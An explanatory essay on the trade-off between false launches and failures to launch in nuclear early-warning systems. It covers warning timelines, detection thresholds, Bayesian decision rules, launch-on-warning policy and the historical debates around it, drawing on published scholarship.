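# False launch and failure to launch: the error trade-off in automated nuclear launch decisions

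## The two errors and the minutes in which they can be made

States with nuclear weapons deter attack largely by threatening to strike back. That threat depends on some weapons surviving the attack, but the United States and Russia both keep missiles in underground silos whose locations the other side knows. Both countries built early-warning networks of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that can detect an attack while the missiles are still in the air. A leader who trusts the warning can fire the silo-based missiles before the incoming warheads reach them. But the leader would be acting before anything had exploded, on an electronic report that could be wrong.

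A false launch occurs when a state fires nuclear weapons in response to an attack that is not happening. A failure to launch occurs when a state does not retaliate against a real attack, because the warning system missed it, people disbelieved the report, or the attack destroyed the means of retaliating.

| | An attack is under way | No attack is under way |
|---|---|---|
| **The state launches** | Retaliation | False launch |
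| **The state does not launch** | Failure to launch | Peace continues |

Marsh, a US Navy lieutenant, drew the same grid in her master's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), and labelled the two correct cells "Bang away!" and "Rest easy". She also assigned a number of minutes to each step of the warning process. A president who believes the report, still has working forces and decides against retaliation has also not launched, but that decision is a policy, not an error of the kind in the lower-left cell.

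The warning system can make two errors of its own. It can report an attack that is not happening (a false alarm) or fail to report a real one (a miss). A false alarm leads to a false launch only if a person or machine acts on it.

### From the satellite to the launch crew

The American warning process begins when a satellite detects the infrared radiation from a missile's burning motor, which Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, says happens about one minute after a Russian launch. The satellite relays its signal to a ground station, and the system compares the heat signature with those of earlier launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look much the same in infrared, as Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained to their Senate colleagues in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, after two false alerts in June 1980.

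In Marsh's reconstruction, a "quick look" report flags a possible launch within 30 seconds. A fuller report follows 90 seconds later, with the probable launch point and direction. After another 30 seconds, the data-gathering system (sensors, links and computers, with operators watching at each step) labels the event a threat or no threat.

Next, large radars in Alaska, Greenland and England scan for land-based missiles flying over the pole, and others on the American coasts scan for missiles from submarines. A radar tracks the object itself and does not depend on the heat of its motor. Dual phenomenology is the rule that two kinds of sensor using different physics must confirm an attack report. This helps catch false alarms because sunlight glinting into an infrared sensor produces no radar echo, and a faulty radar produces no plume of heat. Hart and Goldwater called this rule a fundamental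 design feature of the system, and *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of a more recent Pentagon handbook, still describes two independent sources as the way to get the most credible assessment.

The data go to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America. In the 1980s its staff telephoned the sensor sites to check that they had really detected something, compared the track with a catalogue of more than 4,000 objects in space, and asked about solar activity and scheduled missile tests. The commander then stated a level of confidence. A person makes that judgement, and the Pentagon handbook still describes the assessment as sensor data combined with the NORAD commander's view of whether the data are valid.

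While this goes on, officers at four command posts confer by telephone, at three levels of seriousness:

- A missile display conference brings in the duty officers. They hold thousands a year, nearly all of them routine.
- A threat assessment conference adds senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who can also order steps to protect the forces, for instance having bomber crews prepare for take-off.
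- A missile attack conference adds the president. None had ever taken place when Marsh wrote.

Marsh is not quite consistent about the last step. In one passage the NORAD commander calls the president's conference only with high confidence, and in another with either high or low. The names also belong to the 1980s. Blair describes a single emergency conference that includes the president once confidence reaches "medium". Blair, a former missile launch officer, gives this schedule for a Russian attack with land-based missiles:

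| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A US satellite detects the missile's plume |
| 4 | Early-warning teams must report their confidence: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | Staff notify the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
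| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president orders a response and proves identity with a code; the Pentagon war room transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Launch crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads detonate |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to launch |

On this schedule, the president is briefed before radar contact and starts deliberating on satellite data alone. Data from radar, the second kind of sensor, arrives during the deliberation.

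### What is left for a decision

Blair estimates that the president would have about seven minutes to decide. Marsh estimated 14 to 21 minutes for the same kind of attack. Most of the difference comes from the time each reserves at the end for sending and carrying out the order. Marsh assumed a 30-minute flight and reserved three to six minutes. Blair assumes that warheads start landing at minute 27 and reserves ten minutes, because crews must authenticate the message and the missiles then take five minutes to launch. Blair's allowance looks more realistic. Marsh herself doubted her three-minute figure because it left no time for shock or disbelief among people receiving a real launch order for the first time.

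Submarine-launched missiles leave far less time. Carter (1985), in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, gives a flight time of about 10 minutes for a missile fired from just off the coast, compared with 30 for a land-based one. Marsh assumed 12 minutes. In her model, radar confirms the satellite report between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch, and the NORAD commander needs another half a minute to assess it. If the U.S. launch procedure takes three minutes, the president has at most three minutes to decide. If radar confirmation comes late in that range, or the launch procedure takes six minutes, the president has no time to decide.

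A president could gain time by acting on the satellite report alone. Dual phenomenology determines how much confidence the NORAD commander can report, but in Marsh's account nothing physically stops a president from ordering a launch without radar confirmation. She thought any president with peaceful intentions would wait for the radar. In a submarine attack, though, waiting can use up all the time in which a launch order would still be useful.

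The deadline applies to the missiles in silos. Bombers can take off on warning and come back if the alarm proves false. Submarines at sea can fire later, and in Blair's schedule they fire after the first warheads have landed. A president who misses the deadline therefore loses part of the arsenal, perhaps a large part, and may lose command posts, but can still retaliate.

### Launching on warning and riding out

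Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. Riding out means waiting until nuclear explosions confirm the attack before deciding on a reply. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Operations* (1998), a doctrine manual, compared the two options. Riding out gives leaders more time and makes them unlikely to fire on false indications. However, some forces would be lost on the ground, and damaged communications may make it hard to send orders to the rest. Launching on warning saves the missiles but risks firing them in error, and they cannot be recalled after launch.

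American policy has been to keep the option of launching on warning without relying on it. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, quotes a policy from the Soviet period of not relying on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", while leaving Soviet planners unsure what the United States would do. In 1998 the Air Force repeated in its manual that the country did not rely on the option, but that being able to use it complicated an attacker's calculations. People who argue about the policy sometimes mention only that the United States does not rely on launch on warning, or only that it could launch on warning.

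The usual official phrase, "launch under attack", causes confusion because it can refer to a launch before or after the first detonation. According to *Let's go No-LOW*, an article arguing against the practice, the Pentagon's definition is exactly equivalent to launch on warning, but Russian military experts commonly take the phrase to mean a reply after confirmed detonations. Marsh used launch on warning to mean firing on one type of sensor with low confidence, and launch under attack to mean firing once both types agreed, still before impact.

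Russian has separate terms for strikes launched at different times. The research website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) published notes on them by Gennady Khromov, who worked for decades with the Soviet commission overseeing military industry. A *vstrechnyy udar*, or launch on warning, is launched before the enemy's warheads land. An *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* is launched after the first explosions, while the attack is still going on. An *otvetnyy udar* is launched after the attack. Western writers often translate the second term as launch on warning, apparently wrongly, since the order for that strike is also given only after explosions.

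Khromov says the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning. Its leaders could answer a warning with a "preliminary command" that readied the forces to fire, but the launch itself had to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. This is one well-placed official's testimony about the Soviet period. According to the same website, nobody outside really knows whether Russia has a launch-on-warning option today, although the author sees no reason for the basic principles to have changed.

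There is some evidence the other way. War on the Rocks' *Revelations about Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Policy* cites a published Russian policy that lists reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for nuclear use. This condition allows for launch on warning but doesn't show how the command system would behave. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) wrote that planning for launch on warning continued in both countries. China may be moving the same way. The Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese military power, including those of 2024 and 2025, describe a shift toward launch on warning.

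### How much of the work a machine does

Automation can enter this chain at four levels. At the lowest, a machine detects and people judge what it has detected. At the second, the machine reports that an attack is under way or proposes a response, and a person must approve. At the third, the machine fires unless a person vetoes it. At the highest, it fires with no human step.

The large jump is from requiring approval to allowing a veto. If an official is unreachable, confused or dead, a system that needs approval does nothing, while one that needs a veto to stop it launches. Automated launch covers the last two degrees whenever there is too little time to use a veto. It can also cover the second, because human approval is little more than a formality when a president has one minute to decide on a machine's recommendation.

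The United States is near the bottom of this scale. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated in detecting and tracking possible launches. Computers already did some of the sorting in 1985, but Marsh stressed that an entirely separate computer system controlled missile launches, so a warning computer could not fire anything. Under the Department of Defense handbook, any nuclear use requires the president's explicit authorization.

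Artificial intelligence has not changed this much so far. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judge that bringing AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though some work is under way on the cybersecurity of command networks. They also note that in November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. That commitment rules out a machine that launches weapons on its own, but it allows one that recommends whether to launch, and it does not specify how much time the human must have to decide.

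The public evidence for Russia is weaker. Former US officials interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discuss Perimeter, the Soviet-built system for retaliating if the leadership has been killed, as the usual example of nuclear automation. Public sources do not establish how much of Russia's or China's launch chain runs without people today.

### How a reply can fail to come

A false launch requires a person or machine to respond to an attack that is not happening. Failure to launch has several unrelated causes, so a remedy for one may not fix another.

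The warning system may miss the attack. Blair thinks stealthy Russian cruise missiles fired from submarines off the US coast would probably go undetected until they hit their targets. Launching faster would not help in that case, because there would be no warning to act on.

People may also disbelieve a correct warning. Marsh worried in 1985 that decades without an attack, and the enormity of ordering a nuclear strike, could make officers and presidents hesitate past the deadline. Hart and Goldwater questioned whether the crews, who had handled the erroneous data of June 1980 well, could have dealt with a real attack that arrived just after such data, while they were still looking for the fault.

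The attack may kill the people who can give the order. Carter pointed out that the president's airborne command post was quite vulnerable on its runway, though safe from targeting once in the air. The crew needed several minutes to board, start the engines and take off, and a submarine's missile could arrive within ten minutes of being launched. The law names successors to the president, but a successor who cannot be found, or who has no link to the forces, cannot give the order in time.

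Finally, a valid order may not arrive. Nuclear explosions could cut telephone lines, disrupt satellite signals and destroy the large land transmitters that normally reach submarines. In Carter's day the Navy used an aircraft that trailed an antenna several miles long and rebroadcast the order at very low frequencies, which penetrate a few metres of seawater. The E-6B aircraft does this job, according to the Department of Defense handbook, and can also launch land-based missiles as a backup to the control centres on the ground.

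## Why making one error rarer makes the other more common

A broken radio link can stop a reply however good the warning was, but most other causes of launch errors involve a person or machine judging whether a signal is strong enough to treat as an attack. The threshold is the strength of evidence they require. If officials set it low, harmless events will sometimes cross it, but if they set it high, some real attacks will fall short of it.

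Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote in 1980 that the American infrared satellite system had to be sensitive enough to catch every missile launch without swamping the command posts with irrelevant detections. They called this balance "a continuing problem". In 1979 duty officers held 1,544 missile display conferences about routine events and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America.

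### Two overlapping curves

Suppose the warning system gives every event a single score for signal strength, such as how closely a patch of heat resembles the plume of a known missile. Harmless events vary, so assume their scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Attacks also vary, with cloud, viewing angle and type of missile, so assume their scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 4 and the same standard deviation. The curves overlap, so a score of 2.5 could come from a harmless event or an attack.

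The threshold is a point on this scale, and the system reports anything above it as an attack. The chance of a false alarm is the share of the harmless curve above the threshold. The chance of a miss is the share of the attack curve below it.

With the threshold at 2, halfway between the means, each error has a probability of 2.3%. Raising the threshold to 3 makes false alarms about 17 times rarer, because a harmless event now has to score at least three spreads above its mean to cause one, which happens 0.13% of the time. It also makes misses about seven times more common, because an attack now goes unreported if it scores more than one spread below its mean, which happens 16% of the time.

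| Mean score of attacks | Threshold | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 16% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.13% | 16% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.13% | 0.13% |

These numbers are illustrative, and real signals may not follow bell curves. But whatever the shapes of the two distributions, moving the threshold through the range where they overlap makes one error rarer and the other more common.

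The economist Thomas Schelling (1958) applied this reasoning to nuclear warning in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND Corporation paper on whether two rational opponents could frighten each other into war. Chapter 9 of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960, repeats the argument and gives the example of a radar operator who may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for an attacking plane and set off a strike. Schelling wrote that spending more money and ingenuity on the system can reduce both errors, but that for a given expenditure, a stricter standard against one error is a looser standard against the other. For example, a commander who is willing to retaliate on weaker evidence of an attack will need stronger evidence that the radar shows seagulls before holding back.

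In a footnote, Schelling added that a miss can happen only if there is an attack, which may never come, while a false alarm can happen at any time. If the 1,544 routine conferences of 1979 are a rough count of the harmless events in a year, a false-alarm rate of 2.3% per event would produce about 35 false alarms a year. Even a rate of 0.13% would produce about two a year, which may be intolerable for a system that runs for decades.

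### When both errors can fall

Marsh, whose grid of launch errors appeared at the start, claimed more than Schelling did. She wrote in 1985 that the United States could not lower the probability of one error without raising the probability of the other, and put this down to the nature of the errors themselves. All that remained was to search for the policy with the best balance. (She called a failure to launch "Type I" and a false launch "Type II". A statistician who took "no attack" as the starting assumption would use the labels the other way round.)

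Her claim is correct only if all anyone can do is move the threshold, because better evidence can make both errors rarer. Suppose a better sensor raises the mean score of attacks from 4 to 6 and leaves the spread at 1. A threshold of 3 is then three spreads from both means, so false alarms and misses each have a probability of 0.13%. Both errors are about 17 times rarer than with the old sensor at a threshold of 2. Schelling allowed for this with the qualification "for a given expenditure".

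Marsh's own thesis contains a counterexample. She reported that extra care throughout the warning system after 1980 had greatly reduced false alarms, and that none had occurred since. She did not suggest that the system had become more likely to miss an attack. One repair shows how this was possible. NORAD used to test its links to the other command posts by sending a constant message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. In June 1980 a faulty circuit turned some of the zeros into twos. According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD then changed the test message to carry only the status of the link. This removed one source of false alarms without making the sensors any less sensitive.

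Another change made that summer looks more like a trade-off. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, had been instructed to alert the crews on any indication of attack. Under the new instructions, he would in most conditions first compare NORAD's data with data directly from the warning sensors. The comparison should catch some false alarms, but it takes time that the bombers would need to get away in a real attack.

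Marsh's claim also depends on the observation time being fixed. If the system can average several independent readings of the same event, the random variation partly cancels, and the spread of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. Increasing the gap between the means from four spreads to six therefore takes (6/4)² = 2.25 times as many readings. Observing for 2.25 times as long could cut both error rates from 2.3% to 0.13%.

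This works only if the readings are independent. A broken circuit or sunlight on a cloud can produce the same wrong reading repeatedly. Comparing different kinds of sensor helps, within limits.

The other difficulty is the deadline. In the timeline in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), waiting for radar after the warning teams' first statement of confidence takes six minutes for an ordinary intercontinental missile and 11 minutes for a weapon that enters orbit and leaves it before completing a circuit.

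Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, included this trade-off in a model of how false alarms could lead to nuclear war between the United States and Russia. In their model, requiring warnings from both satellites and radars before acting reduces false alarms, but gives leaders less time to decide than acting on a warning from either one alone.

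Waiting can therefore make the warning system more accurate and still make a failure to launch more likely.

If time runs out before anyone has confirmed or dismissed the report, the outcome depends on whether an unresolved report is treated as a threat. Marsh cites a definition of launch on warning by Sennott and colleagues, who had modelled accidental war before her. Under that definition, a situation that nobody can call a non-threat counts as a threat and leads to a launch. She objected that this did not fully describe how NORAD decides, but it does describe one possible default for an automated system. A designer would have to choose some default, because the system will sometimes reach the deadline with an ambiguous reading.

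### How strong the evidence has to be

The right threshold depends on how likely an attack is and how bad each error would be. A leader looking at a warning can compare the expected harm of launching with that of holding back. The expected harm of launching is the probability that no attack is under way multiplied by the harm a false launch would do. The expected harm of holding back is the probability that an attack is under way multiplied by the harm a failure to launch would do. Launching is the better choice only if holding back has the higher expected harm.

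Both probabilities have to take account of the warning itself, and Bayes' theorem gives the way to do this. Start with the odds of an attack before the warning came in, the prior odds. Multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting this evidence during an attack divided by the probability of getting it when there is no attack. The product is the odds of an attack given the evidence. Putting this into the comparison of costs and rearranging gives the decision rule. Launch only if:

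likelihood ratio > (probability of no attack × cost of false launch) ÷ (probability of attack × cost of failure to launch)

The probabilities on the right are from before the warning. Standley, Nuño and Sharpe derive this test for attack warning in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* and call the right-hand side the critical likelihood ratio. Schelling had given a version without sensor data, in which a player compares the odds that the other side will attack with the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly failing to attack.

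When attack scores average 4, the likelihood ratio at a score of x is e^(4x − 8). It equals 1 at a score of 2, about 55 at a score of 3, and about 3,000 at a score of 4. So a threshold of 2 is right only when the critical ratio is 1, for instance when an attack was as likely as not beforehand and the two errors are equally bad. A threshold of 3 is right when the critical ratio is about 55.

The rule shows how the launch threshold should change when either error becomes more or less harmful, though it does not settle how harmful each error is, which people disagree about enormously. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, considered a retaliatory force that could react within 15 minutes. Such a force might deter an attack, but every warning would make its owner choose between launching at once and riding out a possible attack. Missiles in hardened silos, on submarines or on mobile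 launchers ease this choice because more of them would survive a real attack. This makes a failure to launch less harmful, which raises the critical ratio and lets leaders set a higher threshold without better sensors.

The harm an error does also depends on the action. Starting a bomber's engines does little harm and is reversible, so a fairly weak signal justifies it. Hart and Goldwater reasoned similarly about June 1980, when Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft on false data. They called this prudent because bombers have only minutes to escape, and noted that alerting the crews did not automatically lead to sending them on attack missions.

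Each conference in the sequence requires stronger evidence than the one before. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty officers held 3,850 missile display conferences. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, and none went further. A system like this can use very sensitive sensors at the first step and still require strong evidence at the last, but each step takes time.

The ladder also explains why published counts of false alarms differ so much. Marsh complained that Sennott and his co-author Crissey had counted as a false alarm every conference called to evaluate a possible threat. She counted only displays that wrongly showed missiles heading for territory the United States defends.

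### What an alarm is worth when attacks are rare

The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. Suppose a single sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm for only 1 in 10,000 harmless events. If the chance that any given event is an attack is one in a million beforehand, an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real.

Out of 100 million events, about 100 would be attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. The other 99,999,900 would be harmless, but the sensor would raise a false alarm for 1 in 10,000 of them, or about 10,000. Of the roughly 10,100 alarms, 99 would be real, or about 1%.

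The alarm is still strong evidence, because it raises the probability of attack by a factor of nearly 10,000. But that probability started so low that the alarm is very probably false. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change this. To make an alarm as likely true as false, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about one in a million. For 99% of alarms to be true, the rate would have to be about one in 100 million.

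One in a million is an arbitrary figure, chosen to show the effect. At the 1979 rate of about 1,600 conferences a year, it would mean roughly one attack every 600 years and one false alarm every six years. The true figure is hard to estimate because there is no record of nuclear missile attacks to base it on. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a study of how to treat warning signals, defines these probabilities as degrees of belief and acknowledges that limited evidence can leave them fuzzy.

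Standley and colleagues based their prior on the frequency of wars between states since 1816, and arrived at a probability of about 8.8% a year that a NATO country will be attacked. That figure counts wars of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how likely a missile attack on silos is. They also set the probability of detecting an attack at one, which simplifies the mathematics but removes missed attacks from the analysis.

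A warning can be worth heeding even when an attack is unlikely. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models an intelligence analyst who must either alert a leader now or wait to learn more, and applies the model to Pearl Harbor. Each possible attack was fairly unlikely in December 1941, but the consequences were serious enough that this kind of reasoning might have given decision makers valuable information. But alerting a fleet does far less harm than firing nuclear missiles, so the same evidence could easily justify an alert and fall well short of justifying a launch.

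### What a crisis does to the threshold

Now suppose the same sensor raises the same alarm during a confrontation, when leaders put the prior odds at one in a thousand. The probability that the alarm is real rises from 1% to about 91%. Because the sensor is unchanged, the increase comes entirely from what the leaders believed before the alarm.

The effect on the threshold is just as large. In the earlier example with two curves, where attacks average a score of 4, the decision rule sets the threshold at about 5.5 if the prior odds of an attack are one in a million and the two launch errors are equally bad. The system then raises false alarms in roughly 2.5 of every 100 million harmless events, but misses 93% of attacks. With prior odds of one in a thousand, the threshold drops to about 3.7. The system then misses 39% of attacks, but false alarms become some 4,000 times more common, at about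 1 in 10,000 harmless events.

Lowering the threshold is rational if the danger really has grown that much. If leaders have merely become frightened, they accept thousands of times more false alarms in return for protection against an attack that is no more likely than before. Schelling also warned in his 1960 article that when forces go on extraordinary alert, false alarms and accidents may become more frequent, and people may be more inclined to read meaning into them.

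Barrett and colleagues assume a shift of this kind in their model. In calm periods, leaders require both satellites and radars to report an attack, but in a crisis either one is enough. They acknowledge uncertainty and debate about whether and when either country has worked this way. They also test a case in which leaders would never believe a mistaken warning outside a crisis, so that all the risk of a false launch falls within crises.

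Schelling was mainly interested in what happens when both sides adjust their thresholds at once. He began with two calculating players who each have some small chance of attacking irrationally. Their fears do not reinforce each other. Each player strikes first only if the chance of being attacked is large enough to justify it, and further reasoning about what the other player thinks does not change that decision. In his example, where winning by surprise is worth half as much as peace, striking first is justified when the chance of being attacked is above 50%.

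With an imperfect warning system, a player who grows more afraid can lower his threshold for launching without deciding to attack. This makes him less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to launch by mistake. His opponent then faces a greater danger of attack and has reason to lower his own threshold too. Schelling wrote R for the probability of identifying a real attack and B for the probability of attacking through a false alarm, with B rising as R rises. Each side's B therefore tends to rise with the other's. Depending on the numbers, the process may stabilize or keep escalating.

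However, if the opponent's warning system becomes more reliable, there is a reason to raise the threshold, because a mistaken attack is less likely to catch the opponent unprepared and would therefore have worse consequences. Schelling also assumes in his model that a successful surprise attack wins the war, which is doubtful when both sides have submarines that would survive such an attack.

Both players would be better off if they agreed to use higher thresholds. In the symmetrical version of the game, they would do best with no warning systems, provided that winning by surprise is worth no more than peace. But neither could check that the other was keeping such an agreement, because the threshold depends partly on how long a leader will wait to be sure, which an inspector can't observe by counting radars. Schelling therefore thought that the two sides might do better to improve their warning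 systems, and that it might make sense for the richer side to pay for improvements to the other's.

But he added that better warning does not always make false launches rarer. The two-curve model shows one way this can happen. If the prior odds stay at one in a million and the two errors are equally bad, a better sensor that raises the mean score of attacks from 4 to 5 lowers the decision rule's threshold from about 5.5 to about 5.3. Misses fall from 93% to 60%, but false alarms nearly triple, from 2.5 to about 7 in every 100 million harmless events. This happens because the old sensor was so poor that a sensible leader would mostly ignore it, while the new one is good enough to act on more often. False alarms become rarer than they were with the original sensor only when the mean score of attacks passes about 7. Better evidence makes it possible to reduce both errors, but whether both fall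 depends on how leaders use it.

### Always and never

Military organisations face a related conflict in controlling nuclear weapons. Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, defines the "always/never dilemma" as the requirement that these weapons always launch when ordered and never without proper authorisation. Scott Sagan, a scholar of nuclear accidents, credits the phrase to Peter Feaver in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. Sagan thought political leaders had asked the American commands to do the impossible, because they wanted forces that could strike a huge range of targets at any moment and under every conceivable circumstance.

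The two requirements conflict in much the same way as the two launch errors. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, explains that weapons ready to fire immediately or automatically are more likely to go off inadvertently, while weapons that are disconnected from the command network and heavily safeguarded are more likely to be destroyed or disabled in a crisis.

Still, the "always/never" requirements differ from the two launch errors. If a president believes a false alarm and issues a valid order, the result is a false launch, even though nobody has fired without authorisation. A failure to launch can likewise happen without any crew disobeying, if the president disbelieves a real warning and gives no order. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) discusses a 2020 US Strategic Command instruction that quantifies part of the "always" requirement as the probability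 that crews receive a valid order and carry out every step needed to commit the weapon. A crew that promptly fired on a valid order given because of a false alarm would count as a success by that measure.

As with sensors, better equipment can ease the trade-off. Lindsay expects digital systems to help operators distinguish real warnings from false ones, authenticate orders more securely and keep more command centres connected. But these systems also make the network more complex, let it fail in more complicated ways, and give hackers more places to attack. An intruder could blind the sensors and cause the system to miss an attack, or feed them false data and cause a false alarm.

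## The case that failing to launch is the greater danger

The decision rule for launching treats the probability of an attack as fixed. People who favour a prompt reply object that this probability depends partly on what the attacker expects the defender to do. If so, a state that sets its launch threshold very high to avoid a false launch may make a real attack more likely.

### How vulnerable missiles could invite an attack

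Suppose an attacker is considering a strike on the defender's missiles in their silos. Let p be the probability that the defender fails to launch them in time, G the attacker's gain in that case, and L the attacker's loss if they are launched in time. An attacker who compares expected gain with expected loss will strike only if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means p must be greater than L ÷ (G + L). If the loss would be nine times the gain, p has to exceed 90%, so a one-in-five chance of a prompt launch would be enough to deter the attack. If the defender is certain to wait until an attack has landed, p is 100% and the attacker expects to benefit from striking whenever G is greater than zero.

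Americans worried about this most around 1980, when Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to hit silos. *Insuring Survivability* (1980), a paper on where to base the new MX missile, quotes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's planning assumption that a surprise attack could destroy the land-based missiles "within a very short" time. In *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*, a study for members of Congress, Medalia (1981) reported that many people expected such an attack to destroy perhaps 90% of them. He added that there was reason to act even if that figure was too high, because deterrence depended on what Soviet leaders believed they could destroy.

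In Medalia's account, advocates of prompt launch wanted its risk weighed against the greater chance of war from leaving the missiles vulnerable. Suppose the risk of a deliberate attack is 10 in 10,000 a year. If readiness to launch promptly cuts that to 4 and adds a false-launch risk of 1, the total falls from 10 to 5. But if the risk of attack is only 0.5 in 10,000, prompt launch can remove at most 0.5 while still adding 1, so the total rises however well it deters. These figures are invented, and nobody has good real ones, but they show that the argument works only if the risk of attack is fairly high to start with.

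The main objection is that submarines would survive. If they could devastate the attacker anyway, G is negative and the attacker would be worse off for striking, even with p at 100%. Richard Perle, then a Senate aide, answered this objection in a 1973 debate with the physicist Richard Garwin, who recalled it in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin, 1987* (1987). In Perle's scenario, the Soviet leader would destroy the silos and keep enough missiles back to threaten American cities. The president would then surrender, because using the submarines against Soviet cities would lead the Soviets to destroy American ones.

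Garwin replied that the Soviet leader could make the same threat even if the silos were perfectly safe. A president who would give in under Perle's scenario would give in then too, so saving the silo missiles would not solve the problem. The argument seems right for the extreme case of blackmail against cities, but it is a weaker answer to a planner who wants more missiles left for other targets.

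Today's defenders of the option also point to how much an attacker would have to destroy. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* counts 400 missiles across 450 silos, with 45 launch control centres and an airborne backup, and calls this a formidable challenge to a Russian first strike. This is a stronger reason to keep the missiles than to launch them quickly, because a prompt launch adds less when the silos are harder to destroy.

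### Garwin's case for launch under attack

Garwin rejected Perle's scenario but still thought a prompt-launch capability was worth having. He argued for it in "Launch Under Attack to Redress Minuteman Vulnerability?" (*International Security*, 1979/80). The Minuteman was the main American silo-based missile.

His targeting differed from most nuclear planning at the time. None of the land-based missiles in his scheme would be aimed at Soviet missile forces, according to *'Launch On Warning'* (Schaefer, 1981), an essay opposing the idea. Silos that had just fired would be empty, so there was little point in hitting them. A force that didn't target silos would also be no use for a disarming first strike, which should give Soviet leaders less reason to fire early. But the missiles would have to be aimed at something else, and Schaefer says the usual version aimed them at cities.

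The sensors for such a plan have to detect a launch and show how large the attack is and where it is going. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence official, examined this in a 1970 paper that the National Security Archive has published. He expected satellites and over-the-horizon radar to detect a mass launch, and a newer type of radar to establish with "absolute certainty" the attack's size, origin and targets. The Archive's editors think he was too optimistic about how quickly the radars could do this.

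The size of the attack matters because a single missile might be an accident. In January 1984, a Minuteman missile's guidance computer malfunctioned, and the crew received a message that the missile was starting its launch sequence. Security forces parked a truck on the silo lid. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* cites the incident and asks whether a Russian missile could launch itself. A stray Russian missile would appear on both satellites and radar, so dual phenomenology would confirm it. Only a rule about how many missiles count as an attack would prevent a false launch.

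Medalia, citing Garwin's article among others, listed what the government would have to settle in advance. It would need to decide what share of the force to fire at an attack of a given size, and at which targets. It would also have to choose how to arm the warheads:

- Missiles could leave irrevocably armed, in which case a false launch is final.
- They could leave unarmed and arm only on a signal sent during the flight. Leaders could then fire on weaker evidence and use the flight time to check it. But if the attack destroyed the transmitters, the warheads would arrive as dead weight.
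- They could leave armed, with a signal that disarms them. A broken transmitter would then do nothing to stop a reply to a real attack, or to stop a false launch.

With either kind of signal, Soviet radar operators would still have had no way of telling an unarmed warhead from an armed one, and might have launched their own missiles before learning that the first ones were harmless.

According to Schaefer, Garwin admitted that even his elaborate safeguards would leave some chance of error. He thought the risk was worth taking because he considered the approach morally superior to the alternative, which was apparently to build weapons that could disarm the Soviet Union.

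He was more guarded in the 1987 interview. He said the United States should not plan to rely on launch under attack and that it would be better to have forces that didn't need it. He wanted it as a "last ditch capability" in case the submarines suddenly became vulnerable or Soviet missiles proved more accurate than expected. He also hoped the Soviet Union had the same capability, because leaders who could not respond in time might decide they had to strike first.

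Critics' main objection was that the capability would spread. According to Medalia's summary, they feared, much as Schelling did, that a Soviet Union exposed to mistaken American attacks would feel compelled to adopt launch on warning too. Garwin partly agreed. He said there would be a "hair trigger situation" if both sides had accurate missiles and no other means of retaliating. His case therefore depends on submarines as another means of retaliating, but they also make prompt launch less necessary.

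The argument over safeguards has continued into the 2020s, with the two sides partly addressing different risks. In *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, published by the Arms Control Association, the physicist Frank von Hippel names low cost as the main advantage of launch under attack and accidental launch as its main disadvantage. In a reply published by the Arms Control Association, Matthew Costlow listed manual locks, orders that can inhibit a launch, and software rules that make it far easier to stop a launch than to enable one. But these guard against a launch that nobody ordered. In *The Author Responds*, von Hippel (2024) pointed out that his concern was a mistaken launch that the president had authorised, after less than 10 minutes and under pressure from a Strategic Command convinced that the attack was real.

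### How the option entered American war plans

The military wanted this option well before civilian officials accepted it. Robert McNamara, defence secretary in the 1960s, reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles. (The source is one witness, remembering the meeting later.)

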